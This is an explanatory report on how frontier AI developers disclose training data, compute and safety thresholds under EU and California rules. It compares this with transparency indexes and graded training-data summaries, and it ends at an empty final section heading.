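# Disclosure of training data and safety thresholds by frontier AI developers

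## What do frontier AI developers disclose, and to whom?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Disclosure here means what they tell outsiders about the data behind a model, the choices they made in building it, and the levels of danger at which they promise to act. They publish some of this information on their websites, share some confidentially with government offices or hired evaluators, include some in filings for shareholders, and keep a good deal to themselves. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the field, some developers are very open about their methods, but the public and policymakers know little about how companies build, test and safeguard most advanced models. They know least about the models that companies run only internally.

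### How a company builds a model

Developers begin by gathering text, images and code from across the internet and elsewhere. They then delete duplicates and harmful material, and sometimes examples that contain dangerous knowledge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* points to evidence that the choice of data greatly affects what a system can do and how it tends to behave, and that careful selection can build in strong safeguards. So a company could usefully disclose where its data came from, how much there is and what right it has to use it. Safety researchers would also want to know what data it removed.

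The next stage is pretraining. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training software runs the model on billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but hasn't been trained to behave in a particular way. The facts a company could disclose about this stage are mostly quantities, such as the number of parameters, the dates of the run and the amount of computation used.

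Later training, called post-training, shapes the model's behaviour. Developers first show the model examples of good answers. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and receives a reward for the kind of output the developer wants. Human raters supply the reward when the quality of an answer is a matter of preference, while a program can check answers in mathematics and code. An outsider might ask what the developer rewarded, who did the rating and which tasks the model practised on.

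Developers alternate this training with tests until they are satisfied with the results. They then turn the model into a product by adding web access, standing instructions and filters against dangerous requests, and decide who may use it. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) describes one set of weights that the company released as Claude Fable 5.1 for everyone and as Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, for vetted customers. Disclosures at this stage could include the test results, the standing instructions and the differences between such versions. After release, a company could add a record of what went wrong.

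### Counting computation

One quantity from pretraining and post-training has a special role, because laws use it to decide which companies they cover. Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of numbers with decimal places. For a model that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, the standard approximation for pretraining is

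computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. A model with 1 trillion parameters that reads 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10^25 operations.

That imaginary model would be above the EU's legal threshold and just below California's. The EU AI Act's safety requirements have a threshold of 10^25 operations, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide from the nonprofit evaluator METR. California's *SB 53* (2025) sets its threshold at 10^26. Outsiders can rarely do this calculation for a real model. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives the amount of text only as a ticked box, "More than 10 trillion tokens". *Behold Mythos!*, an article on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, lists the parameter count as undisclosed.

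*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that training computation is the most suitable measure for identifying models that deserve closer scrutiny, because it correlates with capability and risk. A company can also estimate it before training starts. But the correlation has weakened. When legislators drafted the EU AI Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99% of training computation, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now get more of their gains from later training and from data that other models generate.

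Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared models by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a base model predicts text (lower is better). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores 137, below o1. According to IT之家's December 2026 article *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, many of them far fewer.

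Under California's law, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the threshold of 10^26 operations. A company becomes a frontier developer once it has trained, or begun to train, one model above that threshold, but it must publish a report at release only for models that are themselves above it. On that wording, a frontier developer can release a strong model without having to publish a report if the model was trained efficiently enough to stay below the threshold.

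### The documents

A training-data summary publicly describes the kinds and sources of data used to train a model, without including the data itself. EU law requires one, on a standard template. A system card, also called a model card, is published with a model and covers its tests, risks and safeguards. These cards have grown long, and Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs past 200 pages. It has chapters on hacking skills and the model's apparent welfare, but only one paragraph on the sources of the training data.

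A safety framework is a standing policy on how the developer will assess and limit severe risks. It contains safety thresholds, the levels at which the developer says it will add safeguards, delay or stop. These can be capability thresholds, based on what the model can do, or risk thresholds, based on how likely and how severe the harm would be after accounting for safeguards. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a capability threshold called CB-1 for a model that could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. A higher threshold, CB-2, is for a model that could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. In the September card, Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that its new model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Readers of the card need the framework to know what the company had promised to do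 at either level.

A behaviour specification describes how the developer wants a model to act, for instance when it should refuse a request. Anthropic calls its specification a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. This type of document discloses a design decision more directly than the others, because Anthropic designs its later training to instil the values in the constitution. However, a specification records what the developer intends, and only tests can show how far training achieved it.

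State laws in California, New York and Illinois established the transparency report. In California, a developer must publish one when it releases a frontier model, including information such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card can serve as the report. The report does not have to cover training data, which other laws address.

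### From datasheets to Seoul

The main worry behind the earliest of these documents was software that worked worse for some groups of people than for others, and they had little to do with catastrophe. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a record of why and how people collected it, like the datasheets that ship with electronic components. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, proposed a card of a page or two describing a model's intended uses and how its accuracy varied between groups of people.

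Large developers used to disclose technical detail fairly freely. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the parameter count, 175 billion, and the share of training text from each main source. In March 2023, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, architecture, training compute, dataset composition and training method, citing both competition and safety. OpenAI did publish a long system card on the model's risks. Anthropic's 2026 system card similarly covers the model's behavior in tests at length but gives very little information about what went into it.

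In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge to publish safety frameworks and to be open about carrying them out. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) starts from an exception in the pledge. Companies may withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", but they should still share it with "trusted actors" such as their home governments. The exception is wide because each company weighs the harm against the benefit itself. It also accepts that companies may properly give some audiences more detail than others about the same fact.

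### One list of data sources, four audiences

Anthropic tells the public that it trained Claude Opus 5 on Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face, licensed and other private collections, material from its own web crawler, some users' chats, and text and images generated by AI models. It describes the unlicensed private collections as covering "diverse domains and content types". The template has an entry for the most relevant domain names that the crawler visited, but Anthropic names no sites there. It lists types of site, such as technical documentation and mathematics, and says that the addresses include .com, .org and .net. A novelist looking for a particular book learns only that part of the data "comes from acquired physical texts". The names of the largest sites and collections would be more useful to the public than a list of billions of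 web addresses, because rights holders would at least know whom to ask.

A regulator has to judge whether a company obtained its training data lawfully, so how the company got the data matters more than the names of the datasets. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, includes a documentation form for this purpose. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, reproduces the form's entry on data, which covers how the company obtained, selected and annotated the data and how it acquired the rights to use any third party's data. The level of detail depends on the recipient. The EU's AI Office can get the number of parameters to two significant figures, while national authorities and businesses that build on the model get a range. The AI Office has to request the information first, give a legal basis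 and keep the answers confidential. The recommended length for the description of a model's key design choices is only 100 words, though the AI Office can request more.

Outside evaluators, auditors and researchers who check a developer's models or claims may need the training data itself. To confirm that a company removed dangerous virology papers, for example, they have to search or sample the data. Kodama and Chen note that, under the EU code, adequate documentation for evaluators "may include" training data, the behaviour specification and earlier test results, which leaves the company some discretion over what to provide.

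Readers cannot always check findings based on such access. In November 2026 METR published a study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. The study drew on staff interviews and internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. Anthropic redacted much of the published version, so readers have to trust METR on part of the evidence. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

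Investors read the same list of sources for the risk of lawsuits. Companies that sell shares on Wall Street must disclose their risks, as Boston 25 News explained in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, and Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its October 2026 filing to them. These risks include copyright disputes over how companies train models, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Shareholders need to know how much of the data is in dispute and what losing in court might cost, but they have little use for the names of the websites.

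Developers can vary how they frame a fact, as well as how much detail they give, depending on the audience. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentator compared how two documents described one decision. Anthropic's filing listed a delay of "more than a month" in pretraining a new model among the risks to the business. On November 30, eleven days after the shares began trading, chief executive Dario Amodei presented a delay of at least six weeks as a safety measure. The commentator believed that the schedule had changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but pointed out that nobody outside the company had seen the original date.

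### What disclosure is for

The most concrete purpose of disclosure is to help people enforce their rights, since authors and publishers cannot object to uses of their work that they don't know about. This also gives companies a reason to keep quiet. Belfield records the allegation that openness about datasets would expose scraped copyrighted material and give evidence to people who sue. A business that builds a medical or legal product on someone else's model also needs information to understand the model's limits and meet its own legal duties. Under the EU code, it should normally get an answer to its questions within 14 days.

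Belfield argues that disclosure before training helps governments manage risk by giving them time to prepare and figures to cross-check. If a government learns before training that a dataset contains biological sequences, it can prepare to test for dangerous biological skills. If it also knows the planned computation, the size of the dataset, the length of the run and the capability the company expects, it can check whether these are consistent, because known regularities link the amount of training to the result, and ask questions if they aren't. Post-training weakens this relationship, as Kaplan's numbers show, so the check is better at catching large mismatches than at confirming that nothing is wrong.

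Disclosure also lets outsiders hold a company to its promises. If a developer names its evaluators before training and says how many weeks they will have, anyone can later ask whether they got that time. California prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their own frameworks, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The state's legislators also wrote into the law, without citing evidence there, that greater transparency can advance public trust.

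## How much do developers disclose now?

The most detailed count of what AI companies publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have run since 2023. It covers foundation models, which people can adapt to many uses, and so includes both frontier models and some much smaller ones. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), the third edition, scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they tell the public. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each.

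The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then lost most of that gain in 2025. The drop overstates how much openness the industry lost, because the team changed most of the questions in 2025 and scored a different set of companies. The change in companies alone accounts for more than half of the drop.

### How the scoring works

Wan and colleagues call the questions indicators, and each is worth one point. Thirty-four cover what goes into a model, such as the size of the training data and the cost of building the model. Another 30 cover the model and its release, including test results and safety thresholds. The last 36 cover what happens after release, such as how many people use the model and what the company does about misuse. Publishing terms of use, which all 13 companies did, therefore counts as much as describing the training data well enough for someone else to rebuild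 it, which only IBM did.

In April 2025 the team asked 23 companies to report on their flagship models, and seven agreed. Those seven had four weeks, or up to six on request. The team wrote reports for another six companies that it considered too important to omit, using company websites, model cards, research papers and documents filed with regulators. It also had an AI agent search the same sources. For each company, the agent found material that the researchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators, and missed material that they had found on an average of 8. The remaining companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, have no score. One company that declined said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

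Two members of the team scored each company separately on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the others by discussion. Each company then saw its draft scores, even if it had sent no report, and had a week to give a first response. Scores rose by an average of 9.71 points at this stage, and AI21 Labs gained 19. A gap of a few points between two companies therefore means little, since it may only reflect which one had staff available to respond.

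In the table of final scores, "both" means that a company offers a consumer app as well as direct access for software developers.

| Company | Model | Customers | Weights | Report by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | businesses | open | company | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | businesses | closed | company | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | businesses | open | company | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | both | closed | index team | 46 |
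| Google | Gemini 2.5 | both | closed | company | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | businesses | closed | company | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | both | closed | company | 35 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | both | open | index team | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | consumers | open | company | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | both | open | index team | 26 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | both | closed | index team | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | consumers | closed | index team | 14 |
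| xAI | Grok 3 | both | closed | index team | 14 |

### The least open subjects

Companies earned on average 27% of the points for what goes into a model, compared with 46% for the model itself and 49% for what happens after release. The properties of the training data had the lowest average of any subject, 15%, and eight companies scored zero on it. Its five indicators cover the data's size, languages and topics, whether any outsider has access to it, and whether an outsider could reproduce it. The next lowest subjects were how people use the models (25%), computation (26%), the models' impact (29%) and how companies acquire their data (31%). Only IBM named the sources from which it licenses data, although the press has widely reported such deals by other developers.

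Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but none reported how much the test questions overlap with the training data. A model that has seen the questions may be recalling the answers, so readers can't tell how much of a score reflects ability. Only four companies, AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI, tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish less about risks than capabilities because good capability results help to sell a model, while an account of its risks could help people sue.

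Some companies explained why they withheld information. Anthropic said for each of 27 indicators that the information is proprietary. Google's reasons varied with the subject. For example, it worried that details about its training data could help someone poison the data by planting harmful examples in it.

### Why the average fell

Of the 100 indicators, nine are unchanged from 2024, 36 are adapted from old ones and 55 are new. Many became stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point by describing its model's abilities as broadly as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. A few indicators became easier. Companies now need to disclose only their five largest data sources instead of all of them, and a company that lacks a figure, such as the energy used in a rented data centre, can earn the point by naming the supplier that has it. Wan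 and colleagues did not rescore the 2024 reports under the new rules, so nobody can say how many points companies lost because of the stricter questions.

Most of the 17-point drop comes from the change in which companies were scored. The nine companies in both editions fell by an average of only 5 or 6 points. Seven of them fell and two rose (IBM by 31 points and Writer by 16). Some of the 2024 companies are no longer included, and the four newcomers (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney) average 21.5.

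The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's results page. Participation matters because companies can disclose new information in the reports they write. Much of the rise in 2024 came from such disclosures, which covered an average of 16.6 indicators per company. In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports scored an average of 54, while those whose reports the index team wrote averaged 25.

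Secretive companies are probably also less willing to take part, which would explain some of that gap. Wan and colleagues checked this with six indicators that depend on things the public can see anyway, such as a change log or downloadable weights. The companies that wrote reports still scored higher, at 4.6 out of 6 against 3.5 for the others. But this gap is proportionally much smaller than the one in the total scores, which suggests that taking part in itself raises a company's score considerably.

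### Facts that companies stopped giving

Some companies became less open. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024, 1.2 trillion tokens, but gave no figure in 2025. It also stopped publishing the computation, energy and carbon emissions for training. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name one in 2025. Meta once said that it used 16,000 chips of a particular type. A year later it gave the type of chip and the total hours of use, but not the number.

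Most of these companies left their old disclosures public but did not publish the same information for their new flagship models, so the public knows less about the models now in use. Mistral, however, lost its point for open weights because the team scored the open Mistral 7B in 2024 and the closed Medium 3 in 2025. A company can keep some models open while closing others.

Meta's fall from 60 to 31 is harder to attribute to scoring. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 that described the kinds of harmful content the model should avoid, but Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) points out that it published none for Llama 4. Google published a model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5, but so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments.

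### Which companies disclose more

The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points. Those that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two consumer companies averaged about 23. Wan and colleagues think that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products. Amazon scored 39, though, so having business customers doesn't guarantee a high score.

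The top three also train fairly small models. IBM put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and Writer put its own at $7 million to $8 million. AI21 Labs trained Jamba on about 1,500 processors, far fewer than the tens of thousands needed for a frontier model. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry safety body called the Frontier Model Forum, scored between 31 and 46. That range is more informative about frontier developers than IBM's 95. Wan and colleagues suggest that these five want to avoid a very low ranking but see little to gain from a very high one.

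They also argue that the range of scores shows how much disclosure depends on each company's choice. IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing what goes into a model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. But a frontier developer might gain less and lose more than IBM by disclosing as much, because IBM has customers who ask for the information and a $10 million model probably gives rivals less to copy.

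Developers that release their models' weights don't always disclose more than those that keep them closed. The five open-weight developers averaged 50, against about 35 for the eight closed ones. But IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, below the closed developers. Anyone can download open weights, but they don't come with a description of the training data. AI21 Labs scored zero on the properties of its data despite its high overall score.

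### The AI Safety Index

The transparency scores describe models that were current in May 2025, and several companies have since replaced theirs. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos*, a Brazilian news article from October 2026, still treated the 2025 edition as the latest. Wan and colleagues expected later scores on training data to improve, because EU law now requires developers to publish summaries of that data.

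The Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies on how responsibly they develop and release AI. The institute is an advocacy nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks. Its chair, Max Tegmark, says in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the companies "are sprinting toward a cliff".

The index has 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance, information sharing, and preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Staff gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026 and sent out a 35-question survey, which five companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

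Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0. OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C, Meta got a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Letter grades can make small changes look large. OpenAI got a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) with a score of 2.31, only 0.03 higher.

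Five of the nine companies had published a safety framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The reviewers objected that the thresholds rarely contain numbers, which leaves it unclear what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally near a danger level, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do.

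These are judgements about quality, which the transparency index mostly leaves out. Wan and colleagues checked whether a company discloses its thresholds, which seven of their 13 companies did, while the institute's reviewers judged whether such thresholds are any good. DeepSeek and OpenAI have similar transparency scores, at 32 and 35, but the safety reviewers put OpenAI second and failed DeepSeek. DeepSeek earned transparency points by releasing its model's weights and describing some of the computing behind it, a subject on which OpenAI scored zero, while OpenAI published more about risks and safeguards.

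The reviewers also consider conduct that has little to do with disclosure, including military work and the treatment of whistleblowers. Even the information-sharing area covers a company's lobbying, whether it answered the institute's survey, and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, so a company that published everything it knows could still lose marks there. Anthropic's B+ in this area partly reflects openness, since it was the only one of the nine companies to publish both a behaviour specification and its system prompts, the standing instructions it gives its models. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed or what each weighed most heavily.

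### Published facts and true ones

Neither index checks whether companies' disclosures are true. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it "must assume official reports are truthful" and calls this a significant limitation. The transparency index's scorers checked whether each answer contained the required information, but their published method has no step for confirming, for example, that IBM described its data accurately.

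Missing disclosures are also hard to interpret. If a company publishes no test for biological risk, the public can't tell whether it skipped the test, kept the result to itself, or gave the result in confidence to a regulator or hired evaluator.

A company's score also depends partly on how well it answers. For the 2025 edition, the team gave companies a sample answer for each indicator, and almost all of IBM's answers follow the format of the samples. A shared format makes answers easier to compare, but companies can still count different things under the same heading. Only IBM and Writer disclosed what their models cost. IBM attributed $4 million of its $10 million to processing data. Writer listed about $6 million for computing and $1.5 million for research and development, but nothing for data. Its data may have cost almost nothing, or Writer may have counted that cost under another heading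 or left it out.

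## What should developers disclose about training data and design decisions?

Most of the companies that the transparency index approached in 2025 declined to write a report, and nothing obliged them to. Two laws now require developers to disclose some information about training data. Since August 2025, the EU has required companies that release a new general-purpose model there to publish a training-data summary on a standard form. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish information on 12 topics. Both laws deal mainly with where the data came from and require much less about design decisions, such as how a developer mixed and filtered the data or what behaviour it rewarded.

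### The EU template

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires developers to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train a model. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) specifies what the summary must contain. The form covers every stage of training, and developers of open-weight models must also complete it.

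The form begins with the model's identity and a general description of the data, including its languages, the date of the newest material and the amount. The developer gives the amount by ticking one of three boxes for each medium. The top box for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens", so a developer that used 11 trillion tokens and one that used 100 trillion would tick the same box. Open Future, a group that had proposed a stricter template, writes in its critique *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that these ranges leave "considerable room for ambiguity".

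A developer must also name and link to each "large" public dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of all the public datasets it used for a given medium. It therefore never has to name more than 33 per medium. For data under a commercial licence, the developer has to say only that such deals exist and whether they cover text, images, audio or video. The Commission reasons that rights holders already know about these deals because they signed the contracts, though a photographer whose agency signed on behalf of thousands of people may not. The developer has to name other private collections only if the public already knows of them.

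A developer that runs its own web crawler must also name the crawler, describe how it behaves and list the main websites it took content from. The list should cover the top 10% of domain names, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. A larger developer whose crawler took content from 5 million domains would list 500,000 of them, and could post the list as a file.

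This list has a large gap. It excludes pages that reached the model through Common Crawl, because someone other than the developer compiled that archive. Developers report those pages under public datasets, where naming Common Crawl is enough to cover them all. The Commission recommends, but doesn't require, that developers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a particular site.

The form ends with the steps the developer took to respect opt-outs and remove illegal content. The Commission excludes "data selection practices, for example to increase the capability of the model" from this section. It also does not require developers to disclose the exact mixture of sources, because it wanted to protect the way companies curate their data. The form would therefore not require a developer to report that it had deleted legal but dangerous virology papers.

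### California's 12 topics

AB 2013 covers systems released or substantially modified since January 2022. California's *Civil Code section 3111* requires developers to post the documentation on their websites before they make a system available to Californians. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* lists all 12 topics and notes a few exemptions, such as systems built only for flying aircraft. The table lists the topics beside the matching parts of the EU form.

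| Subject | EU template | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | one of three ranges per medium | number of data points, in general ranges |
| Kind of content | description per medium, with languages | types of data points or labels |
| Sources | names of large public datasets; description of the rest | sources or owners of the datasets |
| Websites | top 10% of domains from the developer's own crawling | no separate topic |
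| Licensed data | yes or no, and the medium | whether the developer bought or licensed data |
| Personal data | whether users' data went into training, and from which services | whether the data includes personal or aggregate consumer information |
| Copyright | measures to respect opt-outs | whether any data is under copyright, trademark or patent |
| Cleaning and filtering | measures against illegal content | whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and for what purpose |
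| Synthetic data | names of generating models already on the market; information on others | whether the developer used any |
| Dates | newest data; period of crawling | period of collection; first use in development |
| Purpose of the data | no field, except for crawlers | how the datasets serve the system's purpose |

The EU form is more specific on almost every row, with names and numerical cut-offs where California often accepts a yes or no. But the EU form largely omits California's questions about why developers chose and cleaned their data.

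How much developers disclose under the California statute depends on the meaning of "high-level summary", which the statute does not define. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expected other companies to copy whatever OpenAI and Anthropic posted first. OpenAI's page, which has fewer than 300 words, is therefore a likely model.

### Four questions and two documents

Suppose a photographer wants to know whether a developer trained on her pictures and whether it respected the notice on her website telling AI crawlers to stay away. A safety researcher wants to know what harmful material the developer removed and which AI models generated its synthetic data. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* answers none of these four questions. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) follows the EU template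 and covers version 1.5 of Apertus, a fully open model from Swiss public research institutions. It gives the photographer a way to look for her pictures and partly answers the questions about the crawler notice and harmful material, but it does not answer the one about synthetic data.

OpenAI says that it trains on images and that some of its data "may be protected by copyright", but it names no collection or website. The Swiss team behind Apertus names and links to six large image collections, including a selection of 12 million pictures from LAION, a well-known collection of web images. The photographer can search these for her work, but a match wouldn't quite prove that Apertus learned from her photograph, because the team filtered its datasets before training.

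The only opt-outs OpenAI mentions are for users of its own products. The Swiss team removed material from websites that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025 (usually done through a file called robots.txt), including copies that others had collected as early as 2013. But of the six image collections, the team mentions this filter for only one, MINT-1T, and there it excluded only sites already on its list. A photographer who opted out in 2026 can't tell whether her pictures stayed in the training data, but the disclosure is detailed enough that she knows exactly what to ask.

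OpenAI tells the researcher that it reduces personal information in its training data and uses "a variety of techniques" to improve its models' performance. The Swiss team describes software that recognises toxic text and links to the examples used to train that software. It says it also removed personal information and data with restrictive licences. The team doesn't mention hacking or biological weapons, which would probably interest a safety researcher most, but it has published the code that prepared the text for version 1 and promises the same for version 1.5, so the researcher can look for a filter for those subjects.

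OpenAI confirms that it uses some synthetic data. The Swiss team ticks "yes" for synthetic data but does not name the models that generated it, although the template requires their names.

The two documents have different authors and were written under different laws. OpenAI's EU summary for a newer model, *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), helps separate the effects of these two factors. It tells the photographer that OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, is designed to obey robots.txt. It tells the researcher that GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 produced synthetic data, along with internal and third-party models that OpenAI doesn't name. OpenAI thus disclosed more when the form's questions were more precise.

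OpenAI also avoided some of the Commission's questions. The only dataset it names is Common Crawl. In the field for the top 10% of domains, it lists kinds of site, such as "legal and government resources", instead of domain names. The question about licensing deals has boxes for yes and no, and OpenAI added a third, "Other". The Commission's wording may have encouraged the answer on domains, since its notice describes a list "in a summarised narrative form", but the instructions in the field itself plainly call for domain names and give "example.com" as the pattern.

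### Grading the summaries

In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, researchers at Trinity College Dublin and Mozilla, searched for published EU summaries of training content and found four, plus a Microsoft document with a similar layout. They graded all five in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). They split the EU template into 242 small checks, such as whether the developer had filled in a contact address, and scored each one 1, 0.5 or 0, weighted by importance. The checks on clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness produced a transparency grade, while those on accessibility and comprehension produced a usefulness grade, which measured whether people could act on the information.

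| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A (92.9%) | A+ (97.1%) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | B+ (87.0%) | A (94.7%) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ (82.5%) | B+ (86.0%) |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | B+ (88.0%) | C+ (71.1%) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D (33.3%) | F (24.5%) |

Microsoft had not labelled its document as the legal summary and had left out whole sections. In response to the form's question about public data, the company wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Small teams did much better, so the form is evidently not too hard to fill in.

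A high grade doesn't always mean the public learned much. Blankvoort and colleagues skip checks that don't apply to a model, which is fair to the developer but also lets a short form score well. The template requires very little about licensed data, so Bria AI, which trains only on licensed data, earned an A for usefulness without naming its sources. The graders also worked from the documents, and their method has no step for checking answers against the actual data.

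Apertus's later grades show how much one section can affect the result. In August, AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), from the same Dublin group, gave the new version's summary only a C and a C+. The Swiss team had ticked "yes" for crawlers but given no details, so it lost nearly every point in a section with 46 checks. The transparency total was 54%, evidently because longer sections count for more. The paper's method, a simple average of the eight sections, would give about 83%. The lab has since raised the grades to B+ and A+.

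The lab's August assessment also gave full marks for synthetic data, although the Swiss team had named no models there. It did not mention that the team wrote "N/A" in the field for earlier models on which this one depends, even though the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the page that accompanies the model, describes it as continued training of Apertus 1.0. These are small errors in an unusually open document. They suggest that the grades are a rough guide to how fully a company answered, and that anything important is worth checking in the summaries themselves.

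### Who has published since

None of the five summaries came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, the companies the researchers had checked first. The leading developers still had not published any in March 2026, when *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) pointed out that the duty to do so had applied for seven months. The EU could not enforce that duty until August 2, 2026.

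All six companies have now published at least one summary of training content. OpenAI published its summaries very close to the deadline. The *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated July 29, and the *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated July 30. The timing suggests that the prospect of fines mattered more to OpenAI than the duty to publish.

AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 public summaries of training data by August 7. Only one was from a Chinese company, MiniMax. The lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now has 80, including summaries from DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent. The lab has graded 64 of them. The six leading developers get a C+ or C for transparency and between C and D+ for usefulness.

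In August the lab found that no provider had named the websites it crawled. Most named Common Crawl but not which of its dated editions they used, so a site owner can't tell which copy to search. Some answers were too hedged to commit the company to anything. Microsoft, for example, wrote that it "may use" a method for filtering illegal content. The lab also noted that Reddit had sued Anthropic for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and that Anthropic's summary doesn't clarify the dispute.

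The list of 46 models without a summary is preliminary. It includes several of IBM's Granite models and Writer's Palmyra X5, even though IBM and Writer ranked first and second in the 2025 transparency index. A company can apparently disclose a lot about its data without publishing a summary, or at least without publishing one where researchers can find it. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, have published many summaries but named few sources.

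### Lists of data and reasons for choosing it

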